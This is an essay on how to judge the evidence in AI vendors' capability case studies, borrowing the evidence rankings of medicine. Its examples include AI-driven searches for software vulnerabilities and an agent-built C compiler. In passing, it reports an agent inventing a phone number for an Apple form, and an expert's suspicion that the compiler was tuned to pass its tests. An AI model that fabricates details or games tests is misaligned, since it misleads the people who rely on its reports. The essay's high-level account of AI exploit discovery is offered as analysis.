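# How to grade the evidence in AI vendors' capability case studies

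## Vendor case studies and how medicine ranks evidence

AI developers often show what a new model can do by describing work it has done. A recent example is Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026). Over a few months, Anthropic researchers used an unreleased model to look for critical security flaws in widely used browsers and operating systems. They described five attack chains, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, that needed little or no user action.

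In a vendor case study, the developer of an AI system, or a partner the developer gave access to, reports what the system did on real work. Its advantage over a score on test questions is that the work is real. But few vendor case studies include a comparison group, and the result depends on more than the model.

At least three factors besides the model affect a result: the harness, the effort and the focus. The harness is the software engineers build around a model to give it tools, instructions, repeated attempts and checks. Effort is the computing budget, the number of runs, the calendar time and the human hours that went into the result. Focus is the choice of targets and kinds of result that people and the system worked towards. If a developer reports twice as many flaws this spring as last autumn, the increase could come from a better model, a harness that now tests each suspected flaw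 automatically, a computing budget ten times larger, or a decision to search old code that nobody had looked at for years.

### Five claims in one case study

A reader can take at least five claims from a single case study, and each needs its own evidence.

The existence claim is that the system did something at least once, such as finding a serious flaw in Chrome. One confirmed instance establishes it. A frequency claim is about how often the system succeeds. The five attack chains cannot support one by themselves, because they could have come from six attempts or six thousand, so a reader would also need to know the number of attempts.

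Claims about the size of a gain depend on the unit of counting as well as on a baseline. For example, AI models now find many flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's engineers used to group the memory safety flaws they had found internally under a single CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They now publish a separate advisory for each flaw. Forty flaws that once made one entry would now make forty, with no change in the browser or the model. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, reported the new rule and warned that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors need not assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.

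An attribution claim is that a particular cause, usually the new model, produced the difference in results. Supporting it requires showing what the old model would have done with the same harness, effort and focus. A transfer claim is that the same thing will happen elsewhere, whether in another company's code, with a plainer harness, or with less expert staff.

Methodologists discuss attribution as internal validity and transfer as external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, distinguishes the two. An experiment can show convincingly that access to an AI system raised its participants' performance, yet provide evidence only about that combination of system, task and users. Even excellent evidence for one of the five claims may therefore leave another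 unsupported. Medicine has the most to offer on attribution, because doctors have long had to ask whether a patient got better because of the treatment.

### From the case report to the randomised trial

When a patient recovers after taking a new drug, the drug may have worked, but people also recover on their own, receive other care at the same time, and differ from one another to begin with. The main research designs in medicine form a rough sequence, each removing a source of error that the previous one left.

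A case report describes one patient, who may be unusual and whom the author may have chosen because the outcome was striking. A case series describes several patients who received the same treatment, so it doesn't depend on one unusual patient. If it includes everyone the authors treated, it also avoids selecting only the successes. But it has no comparison group, so readers can't tell how the patients would have fared untreated.

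A before-and-after comparison supplies a baseline by measuring the same patient, ward or town before and after a change. Because each is compared with itself, lasting differences between patients, wards or towns don't affect the result. But if an illness was about to pass anyway, the drug may be wrongly credited with the recovery. In a historically controlled study, researchers instead compare the treated patients with a historical control, a group from an earlier period who had the same illness and did not receive the treatment. The earlier patients had the same chance of recovering by themselves, so natural recovery no longer counts in the drug's favour. The comparison can still mislead, because diagnosis, nursing and other drugs may all have improved between the two periods.

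A concurrent non-randomised comparison closes that gap, because researchers observe treated and untreated people over the same period. Its most common form is the cohort study, which follows both groups forward in time. But someone chose who got the drug, and if doctors gave it to their fitter patients, fitness is a confounder, a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that affects the result. Statisticians can adjust for the confounders they have measured. *Study design* (Farewell and Farewell, 2016) cites a review which concluded that such comparisons can mislead seriously even when the groups look alike on the main factors that predict recovery.

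A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, which removes the bias that comes from people choosing who receives it. On average, randomisation also balances confounders between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure. Giving the treatment to every second patient might balance the groups equally well, as Farewell and Farewell note, but a doctor who can predict the next assignment can interfere with it.

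Doctors can still treat the two groups differently after randomisation. Other care that changes along with the treatment is called a co-intervention. The usual safeguard is blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who received what.

One variant is the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in random order, so the comparison is within the same person. The design fails if the first treatment's effect carries over into the second period. A doctor can also run an n-of-1 trial, which is a crossover trial on a single patient who switches between treatments several times.

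### How the rankings arose

In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which advised on preventive care, published one of the first explicit rankings of medical evidence. The Task Force considered only study design, rating randomised trials as good evidence (level I), cohort and case-control studies as fair (level II) and expert opinion as poor (level III). The level determined the strength of a recommendation. Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004), in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, judged this scheme too simple because it left open whether a small, badly designed trial still deserved level I, or whether observational studies had to stay at level II however convincing they were.

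The Task Force loosened its own scheme. *Methodology of the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care* (2000) divides level II into three parts, and the lowest includes comparisons between times or places and dramatic results from uncontrolled studies. Dingle's *Methodology*, a chapter on the Task Force's procedures, also allows that a poorly designed randomised trial may be less persuasive than a well-designed non-experimental study.

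Another weakness of most rankings was that they covered only treatment and prevention, while a doctor on call at night also needs to know how common a disease is or whether a test is accurate. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine released its first set of levels in 2000 to cover these questions as well, and revised them in 2011. *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (Howick, Chalmers and colleagues, 2011) gives a separate ranking for each of seven questions. Two of these rankings show how much the order depends on the question.

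| Level | Does this treatment help? | How common is the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials or n-of-1 trials | Local and current random sample survey, or census |
| 2 | Randomised trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect | Systematic review of surveys that allow matching to local circumstances |
| 3 | Non-randomised controlled cohort or follow-up study | Local non-random sample |
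| 4 | Case series, case-control study or historically controlled study | Case series |
| 5 | Reasoning from mechanism | (none) |

The right-hand column, for frequency claims, does not include randomised trials. A frequency claim needs a proper sample of attempts, and an experiment that answers the attribution question perfectly may not supply one. The left-hand column, for attribution claims, puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top, together with n-of-1 trials, which have one patient each. A single randomised trial of any size is at level 2, while case series of any length and historical controls are at level 4. The ranking depends less on the number of patients than on control over which patients get which treatment and when. No row of the full table covers existence claims, presumably because knowing that one patient recovered does little to help a clinician choose a treatment.

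Howick and his colleagues meant the levels as a shortcut to the likely best evidence. In its introduction to the levels, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine compares the study designs to five boxes and asks which one a doctor with only a few minutes should open first. The ranking has exceptions, because an observational study with a dramatic effect can provide stronger evidence than a systematic review of a few inconclusive trials.

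### GRADE, step by step

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) replaces the fixed ranking with a procedure. It came out of a comparison of six prominent grading systems, in which twelve assessors judged each system against twelve criteria. Most of the assessors had helped to develop one of the systems. They agreed little about the merits of each system but concluded that all six had important shortcomings. By 2008, more than 25 organisations, including the World Health Organization, had adopted GRADE.

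*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers first decide whether to rate the claim that a treatment has any effect or the claim that its effect is large enough to matter. The choice can change the rating, since reviewers might be quite certain that a drug lowers blood pressure, but by too little to help anyone. They then rate all the studies relevant to the claim together, separately for each outcome.

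*GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) defines four levels for the rating. "High" means further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate. "Moderate" means further research is likely to have an important impact on that confidence and may change the estimate. "Low" means further research is very likely to have an important impact on that confidence and is likely to change the estimate. "Very low" means any estimate is very uncertain. Current guidance uses the term "certainty" of evidence where the 2008 paper used "quality".

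Randomised trials start at a rating of high and non-randomised studies at low, because the groups in non-randomised studies may still differ after every adjustment. Some reviewers now use ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist for confounding, and start everything at high, as *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest* did. They then lower the rating for confounding under risk of bias, and both methods should give the same final rating.

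From the starting level, reviewers can rate down for five reasons:

- Risk of bias, where the studies had flaws in design or conduct, such as assignments that doctors could foresee or patients who dropped out of sight.
- Inconsistency, where studies of the same question gave conflicting results.
- Indirectness, where researchers measured something other than what the decision turns on. The US Food and Drug Administration licensed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. A randomised trial later showed that they increased sudden death.
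- Imprecision, where the data leave too wide a range of possible effects. One sound trial of an antibiotic for gum disease had 28 patients, and its result was compatible with a substantial benefit and with a large harm.
- Publication bias, where unfavourable results stayed in the drawer. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the same agency, it judged 38 positive, and 37 of those reached print. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared as if they had been positive.

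Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, apply the first of these reasons strictly to studies without a concurrent comparison group. A case series starts at low certainty and almost always falls to very low, and comparisons with historical controls are almost always at high risk of bias. Anthropic's five attack chains would rate very low as evidence that the new model caused the discoveries. GRADE rates estimates of effect, so it does not apply to the chains as evidence that the discoveries happened.

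A study without a control group can still provide strong evidence about events that almost never occur without the treatment. Researchers followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy and found bleeding in 1.64 per thousand and perforation in 0.85 per thousand. People who have not had a colonoscopy hardly ever have either in a given month, so a control group would have added almost nothing, and the certainty of the evidence is high.

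Reviewers can also raise the rating of non-randomised studies if they have found no reason to lower it. The most important reason to raise it is a large effect. Guyatt and colleagues consider raising the rating by one level if the treated group's risk is more than twice or less than half the comparison group's, and by two levels if it is more than five times or less than a fifth. They reason that a confounder is unlikely to be strong enough to produce such a ratio. In a review of observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the rating by one level, from low to moderate.

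The second ground is a dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect. Such a gradient can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer rates rose with the amount of coffee people drank, but heavy coffee drinkers were also heavy smokers, and smoking was the cause.

The third ground applies when every plausible bias would have shrunk the effect and the effect appeared anyway. The 2008 paper and *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* include it, but the 2025 rules list only the first two grounds and treat the direction of bias as a reason not to rate down. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, for example, doctors who knew a patient was taking an extra drug would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still showed no important increase in side effects, so the reviewers rightly did not rate the evidence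 down.

Hormone replacement therapy illustrates the whole procedure. For a decade, organisations recommended that doctors encourage women to take hormones after the menopause, largely because they believed this protected the heart. The claim to rate is that the therapy lowers cardiovascular risk. The evidence came from observational studies, so its rating starts at low, which already accounts for possible differences between women who took hormones and those who did not. The studies disagreed with one another, which lowers the rating to very low. Under the 2025 rules, evidence that has been rated down cannot then be rated up, so the final rating is very low. Randomised trials published in 1998 and 2002 then found that the therapy did not reduce cardiovascular risk and might even increase it. Doctors could not have predicted that result from the rating, but Guyatt and colleagues argue that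 the rating would have tempered the recommendations in the meantime.

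## What a single verified case can prove

Existence claims, which GRADE does not cover, rest on the argument that if a system succeeded once, it can succeed under the conditions of that run. The argument requires that the success was real, that the system produced it, and that the answer was not available to the system beforehand. If all three hold, a thousand unreported failures would not refute the claim.

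A single verified case proves only that a system can produce the result under the conditions of that run, including the harness, effort and focus. If a system finds a flaw after a month of computing, with experts choosing its targets, the case doesn't show what the system would find alone in an afternoon.

### Case reports that need no further study

Doctors usually treat a case report as a reason to do a proper study. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argued that some reports of harm from a drug are convincing without one. They described four kinds:

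- The drug, or a substance the body made from it, turns up in the patient's tissues, as when a kidney stone consists of the drug.
- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as an ulcer in the gullet where a tablet lodged.
- A physical or chemical test demonstrates the damage or disturbance that the drug caused.
- The patient develops an infection from a live organism in the product, such as the weakened germ in some vaccines, or from contamination.

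In all four, the evidence of the cause is in the patient's body, so a comparison group would add little. In *Gold standards in pharmacovigilance*, Hauben and Aronson (2007) went on to propose such reports as a gold standard for drug safety monitoring, which otherwise relies heavily on much weaker anecdotes.

Most reactions leave no such trace. A rash, for example, looks much the same whatever caused it. In these cases, a doctor can withdraw the drug and later reintroduce it. A rash that fades after withdrawal may have been about to fade anyway. But if it returns when the patient takes the drug again, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation, and each further cycle with the same result makes it less likely still. An n-of-1 trial is a planned version of this test.

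Doctors rarely have this evidence. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, a study from an Ethiopian hospital, covers 52 suspected reactions assessed with a standard questionnaire. Twenty-two patients improved when the drug was stopped, two did not, and for the other 28 the answer was unknown. When doctors gave the drug again, the reaction returned in four patients but not in six. For 41 the answer was unknown, presumably because doctors seldom want to repeat a treatment that may have done harm.

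Without reintroducing the drug, doctors have to rely on timing and on ruling out other causes. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a widely used scale for this. A reaction is "unlikely" to come from the drug if the timing is wrong, "possible" if the timing fits but another explanation exists, and "probable" if the timing fits and nothing else explains it. On that scale, a rise in discoveries after a new model arrived would count as a "possible" effect of the model if the harness or the budget had also changed.

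### Open-world evaluations

Some AI researchers also defend learning from very few cases. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, define open-world evaluations as long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers assess by studying a small number of runs closely, instead of scoring a large number automatically. They use five dimensions to recognise one:

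- The agent works with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only one or a few tasks.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on the logs, the record of what the agent did.

Whether a case study qualifies doesn't depend on any single dimension. Some vendor case studies do, but Kapoor and colleagues would include work such as Anthropic's search for flaws in Firefox only if someone had publicly and systematically documented the agent's role.

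Kapoor and colleagues' case for small samples depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Measuring average performance takes many tasks, but far fewer are needed to measure best-case performance, meaning what an agent can do with ample resources and some help around incidental obstacles. Giving that help on hundreds of tasks would be impractical. They want to know the best case because something possible today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and institutions need time to prepare. They describe the aim as finding an upper bound on what agents can do, but strictly, one success gives a lower bound on the best case. The system can do at least this much, and might do more with a better harness.

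Open-world evaluations cannot reliably rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. A single success is also weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. If the agent can use the internet, evaluators may struggle to tell whether it solved the problem or looked up the solution, and this gets harder as more material goes online.

In a trial of the method, Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw, was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, posted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. The only avoidable intervention came when the agent could not find login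 details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

The agent met the researchers' standard for success, which was getting the app published, but that standard was modest. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store page shows a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The logs also record the agent inventing a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

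Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from this test and ten earlier evaluations. Evaluators should state which capability they are measuring, record every human intervention, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, do trial runs first, and report the cost. Almost every evaluation they surveyed lacked at least one important item: a clear statement of the capability, a record of interventions, public logs, or cost reported alongside capability. Readers need the statement to know what counts as success, and the record and logs to tell whether the agent or a human achieved it.

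### Whether the success was real

Someone qualified has to decide whether a reported result counts, a step known as adjudication. On 5 November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, received an automated email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. It reported 45 security vulnerabilities in their code, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the maintainers initially confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

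The case still shows that the scanner can find vulnerabilities, and 41 of its 45 reports identified something that needed fixing. But the headline number falls from 45 to five when only vulnerabilities are counted. Some of that drop may be due to the curl project's standards, because the project had been gradually raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability and now classes more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Stenberg does not say how many of the other 36 problems would have passed under the old threshold, so the five are hard to compare with earlier counts, including the single flaw from a May scan that he described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He also did not know which model the scanner used, so the case provides little evidence about any particular model.

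Judges can also be inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). One acceptance of an AI-written paper is therefore much weaker proof of success than a working exploit.

Outsiders can judge published software for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic released a C compiler that its agents had written. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable version of Linux for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of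 the tests in most standard suites. Carlini also reported that it could not yet replace a real compiler, and that the programs it produced ran slower than those from GCC, the long-established open-source compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

Outside testers got mixed results. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without an error, but the final step that joins them into one program failed. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's tools for the last steps, which may explain the difference. The same tester used Claude's compiler to build SQLite, a database program, which gave correct answers but took over two hours on a benchmark that SQLite built by GCC without optimisation finished in ten seconds. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satire with real measurements,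 found that performance fell by more than 70% on average across eight standard workloads.

It was harder to tell whether the agents had written a general compiler or one fitted to Carlini's tests. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the Clang compiler, suspected it was fitted to the tests. He thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests and expected the compiler to do poorly on code the tests didn't cover.

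Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that generate random test programs, used two of them to check the compiler. In an earlier trial with these tools, it had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. After Regehr had a different AI system, OpenAI's Codex, fix 11 bugs, about 200,000 programs from each tool turned up no mistranslations. For the part of C these tools cover, then, the design was sounder than Lattner had feared. Regehr still thought that people who work on production compilers would not find the compiler even a useful prototype.

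Kapoor and colleagues consider the compiler strong evidence that agents can work productively on a well-specified task for a long time, but weaker evidence that their output is fit for use. They think much of the argument over the compiler arose because Anthropic had not made clear which of the two it was measuring.

### Whose work it was

Anthropic's agents wrote the compiler's code, but Carlini did a good deal to make that possible, mostly by working on the tests, the feedback and the rest of the agents' environment. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini built an automatic check that ran on every change.

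The Linux kernel needed more help because all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the bug was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. The finished compiler also calls GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because the agents never managed to make their own code for that stage small enough.

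The existence claim still holds, but it should include the help the model had. Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler that can build most of Linux, with Carlini's tests and with GCC to check against. Someone who has no expert to write the tests, or whose task has no finished program like GCC to check against, has less reason to expect the same result.

An engineer could use the doctor's method to find out how much the model itself contributed, by putting the old model into the same harness and then bringing the new one back. This is easier with software than with patients because the engineer can restore the code to exactly its earlier state. Carlini did something like the first half by giving every model in the Claude 4 series the same project. The earliest Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.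 The progression suggests that the model mattered, but Carlini does not say whether the earlier models had the same harness, tests and budget.

### Whether the answer was already available

Carlini's agents had no internet access, but they may have learned much of the answer in training. Lattner thinks the code of GCC and of LLVM, another major compiler project, was clearly in the training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into the programming language Rust. Regehr similarly argues that Codex must have seen many C compilers before it fixed the bugs.

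Whether drawing on earlier compilers undermines the result depends on the claim. Lattner, who learned from GCC while building Clang, calls it ridiculous to criticise the compiler for this. Knowledge of earlier programs is part of the ability to build a large program of a familiar kind, so the result still supports the claim that agents can do that. It is no evidence that they can design something new, and Lattner found nothing novel in the compiler.

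Stenberg applies the same reasoning to two Rust rewrites of curl from 2026, one at a stated cost of $8,600. AI models had trained on curl's code for years, and the project has extensive documentation and thousands of tests. The agents only had to convert the code and polish it until the tests passed.

Evaluators can rule out this kind of help by choosing a question whose answer nobody has published. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is receiving data that no longer resemble what it was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, a $3,000 budget for the model and additional computing for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the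 agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They were impressed by the literature searches and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments without trouble. They also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and wrote up what was left. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

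### What a failure can prove

A failed run is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the failure may come from a poor harness, too little time or bad luck. Kirgis and colleagues tried to address these explanations. They intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. A lack of resources probably didn't cause the failure, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

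To check whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own harness. The new agent improved on the first by finding real data that had changed over time, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. It spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were again too small and it made no original contribution.

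The repeat makes it less likely that a fault peculiar to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 explains the result. Because the model and the harness changed together, it cannot show what either contributed. It also covers only one of the two questions. In the main test, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues accordingly call their evidence preliminary. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited, and they planned further tests with newer models and better harnesses.

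## Case series and the missing denominator

When a developer reports several successes, the list is a case series, and it usually lacks a denominator, the number of attempts the successes came from. Readers naturally take a long list as a sign that the system succeeds often, so the number of failed runs matters a great deal, even though one failed run proves little.

### Why successes alone give no rate

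Suppose a system has the same probability p of succeeding on every run, and the runs are independent. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 0.1% chance of success per run, the chance that it fails all of 1,000 runs is (0.999)^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A developer who runs it 1,000 times will probably have a success to publish, even though it fails 99.9% of the time.

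| Chance of success per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A system that succeeds in 1% of runs and is run 100 times is about as likely to produce at least one success as a system that succeeds in 0.1% of runs and is run 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the success can't tell which system produced it. A longer list of successes doesn't solve the problem, because you would expect five successes from ten runs at a 50% success rate or from 1,000 runs at 0.5%.

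Real runs rarely meet the formula's assumptions. If the chance of success varies between targets, using the average chance underestimates the probability of at least one success. For example, if a system is certain to succeed on one target in 1,000 and cannot succeed on the rest, its average chance is 0.1%, but trying all 1,000 is certain to produce a success. If the runs share a weakness, the formula overestimates the probability of success, because a model that cannot produce an idea the problem requires may fail every time.

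### Eight questions for a case series

In 2018 Murad and colleagues proposed a tool for judging case reports and case series, which they suggest using when no better evidence is available. *Occurrence of Central Nervous System Complications of Respiratory Syncytial Virus Infections*, a review that used the tool, lists its eight questions. They fall into four domains:

- Selection: do the patients represent everyone the investigator saw, or might similar patients have gone unreported?
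- Ascertainment: did the investigator adequately establish what the patients were exposed to? Did the investigator adequately establish the outcome?
- Causality: did the investigator rule out other causes? Did the effect return when the patient took the drug again? Did it vary with the dose? Was follow-up long enough for outcomes to occur?
- Reporting: is there enough detail for others to repeat the work or apply it to their own practice?

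The review left out two questions that Murad and colleagues designed for drug reactions, one about retaking the drug and one about dose, but both suit AI systems well.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is a good test of the tool. Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described what Anthropic's researchers had found with it over the previous month.

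### Selection: three flaws out of thousands

Carlini and colleagues discussed three previously unknown flaws at length and reported thousands more that they believed to be of high or critical severity. They picked the three as particularly interesting, but had few to choose from because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. One of the three was still unpatched, so they described it only in outline.

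These two filters may bias the sample in opposite directions. Choosing interesting flaws makes the sample more impressive than the full set. Secrecy may make it less impressive, since Carlini and colleagues say that the exploits (working attacks built on the flaws) they could discuss were the simplest ones. Either way, the three are not a representative sample of the thousands.

Carlini and colleagues did give partial denominators for several searches:

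| Search | Attempts | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | The flaw described, and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg, a library for processing audio and video | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | The flaw described, and several other important ones |
| Linux kernel, attacks from another machine | Several thousand scans | Not stated | Flaws, but no working exploit |
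| Linux kernel, flaws already public | 40, which the model chose from 100 | Under $2,000 for one exploit | Working exploits for more than half, two of them described |

The run that found the main OpenBSD flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The $20,000 spent on the whole search is a better guide to what a similar search would cost. That is about 400 times higher, though it also paid for several dozen other findings.

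Each of the 1,000 runs concentrated on a different file, and the researchers started with the files that Claude had ranked as most likely to contain interesting bugs. An agent assigned to the right file presumably had a much better chance of finding the flaw than the average across all runs, and most of the others had almost none. Even if the runs had been identical attempts and only one had found the flaw, the best estimate of 0.1% per run would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.003% to 0.6%, so one success gives only a rough rate even with the denominator.

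Carlini and colleagues also chose this flaw after the search, because it was the most critical one they had found in OpenBSD. Any search that finds several flaws will turn up a worst one, so a striking example partly reflects the number of runs.

### Ascertainment: the model's part and the severity of the flaws

For an AI system, the exposure is the model together with its harness and any human help. Carlini and colleagues document this well for most of the flaws. Each agent worked on a copy of the software, without internet access, from a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. In almost every case, nobody intervened after that. For the browser exploits, the model built the first version by itself, but the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe, so they share the credit for the final versions.

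The outcome was also fairly easy to establish for most flaws. Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects forbidden memory access while a program runs, can almost always confirm a memory error. No equivalent tool exists for logic flaws, in which the code runs normally but allows something its designers meant to prevent.

Severity takes more judgement. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that they would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity if these results held for the remaining findings. But the sample was probably not representative, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first. The 89% also combines all the severity levels, so agreement on the critical ones could have been much lower.

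Later figures suggest that April's estimate of over a thousand critical flaws was probably too high. Anthropic (2026) maintains a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had rated the severity of 1,868 findings in its public ledger. They agreed exactly with Claude on 88%, almost the same share as in April, but upheld only 170 (56%) of the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical. Overall agreement stayed at 88% because Claude had rated most of the findings as high severity, and the firms upheld 96% of those. Including findings they raised to critical, the firms counted 189 critical flaws, compared with Claude's 302. The dashboard combines several Claude models, so the correction for Mythos Preview alone may differ.

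Readers can also easily mistake one denominator for another on the dashboard. The firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. A maintainer can use that percentage to judge how far to trust a reviewed report, but it may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, which the firms had not reviewed. To calculate a success rate per attempt, readers would need Anthropic to publish the number of runs. The firms also counted a flaw as valid if someone had already reported it or if the maintainer was unlikely to fix it, and maintainers can be stricter, as curl's were.

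### Causality: repeats, doses and follow-up

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on unknown flaws so that the model could not have reproduced memorized answers. This precaution was sensible, because when they asked the model to exploit flaws that were already public, it referred to published instructions in a few cases.

Effort and focus are harder to rule out as explanations. An older model might also have found serious flaws with 1,000 runs on OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues reduce this doubt by using the harness from their earlier searches and running older models through some of the same tests.

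Repeating a run on the same file, with the flaw still in it, is like giving a patient the drug again. If nine repeats in ten found the flaw, luck would have played little part in the discovery. Carlini and colleagues give no such figure for OpenBSD. They also give only totals. A plot of the number of distinct flaws against the number of runs would serve as a dose-response curve, showing whether another $20,000 of runs was likely to find as much as the first.

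In April it was much too early to tell how maintainers would respond to the findings. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, or 12% of those reported. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the security firms' confirmations, but a slow one. The 12% is a poor estimate of the share of reports worth making, because some of the unpatched flaws are waiting for a maintainer with time to fix them.

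### Reporting: what the hashes prove

Carlini and colleagues describe the harness in enough detail for another team to build something similar. But most outsiders could not use the model, and nobody outside the disclosure process could examine the unpatched flaws. Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes as a partial remedy.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. With the function Anthropic used, no one knows a practical way to work out the file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a report now and the report later, and anyone can check that the two match.

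If a released document matches its hash, the company had that exact document when it published the hash, so it can't find a flaw in July and pretend to have known about it in April. A match does not prove that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help. Until the company releases the document, the hash proves nothing about the contents, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. The 15 hashes cover only a handful of the thousands of reported flaws, and some flaws have two hashes, one for the report and one for the code that demonstrates the flaw.

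Anthropic's hashes do not supply the missing denominator either, because the company published them after the searches had succeeded. They commit it to disclosing certain successes but leave out every search that found nothing. Medical researchers, by contrast, register trials before they start, so that others can notice when a result never appears.

Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. In July the post still showed the hashes.

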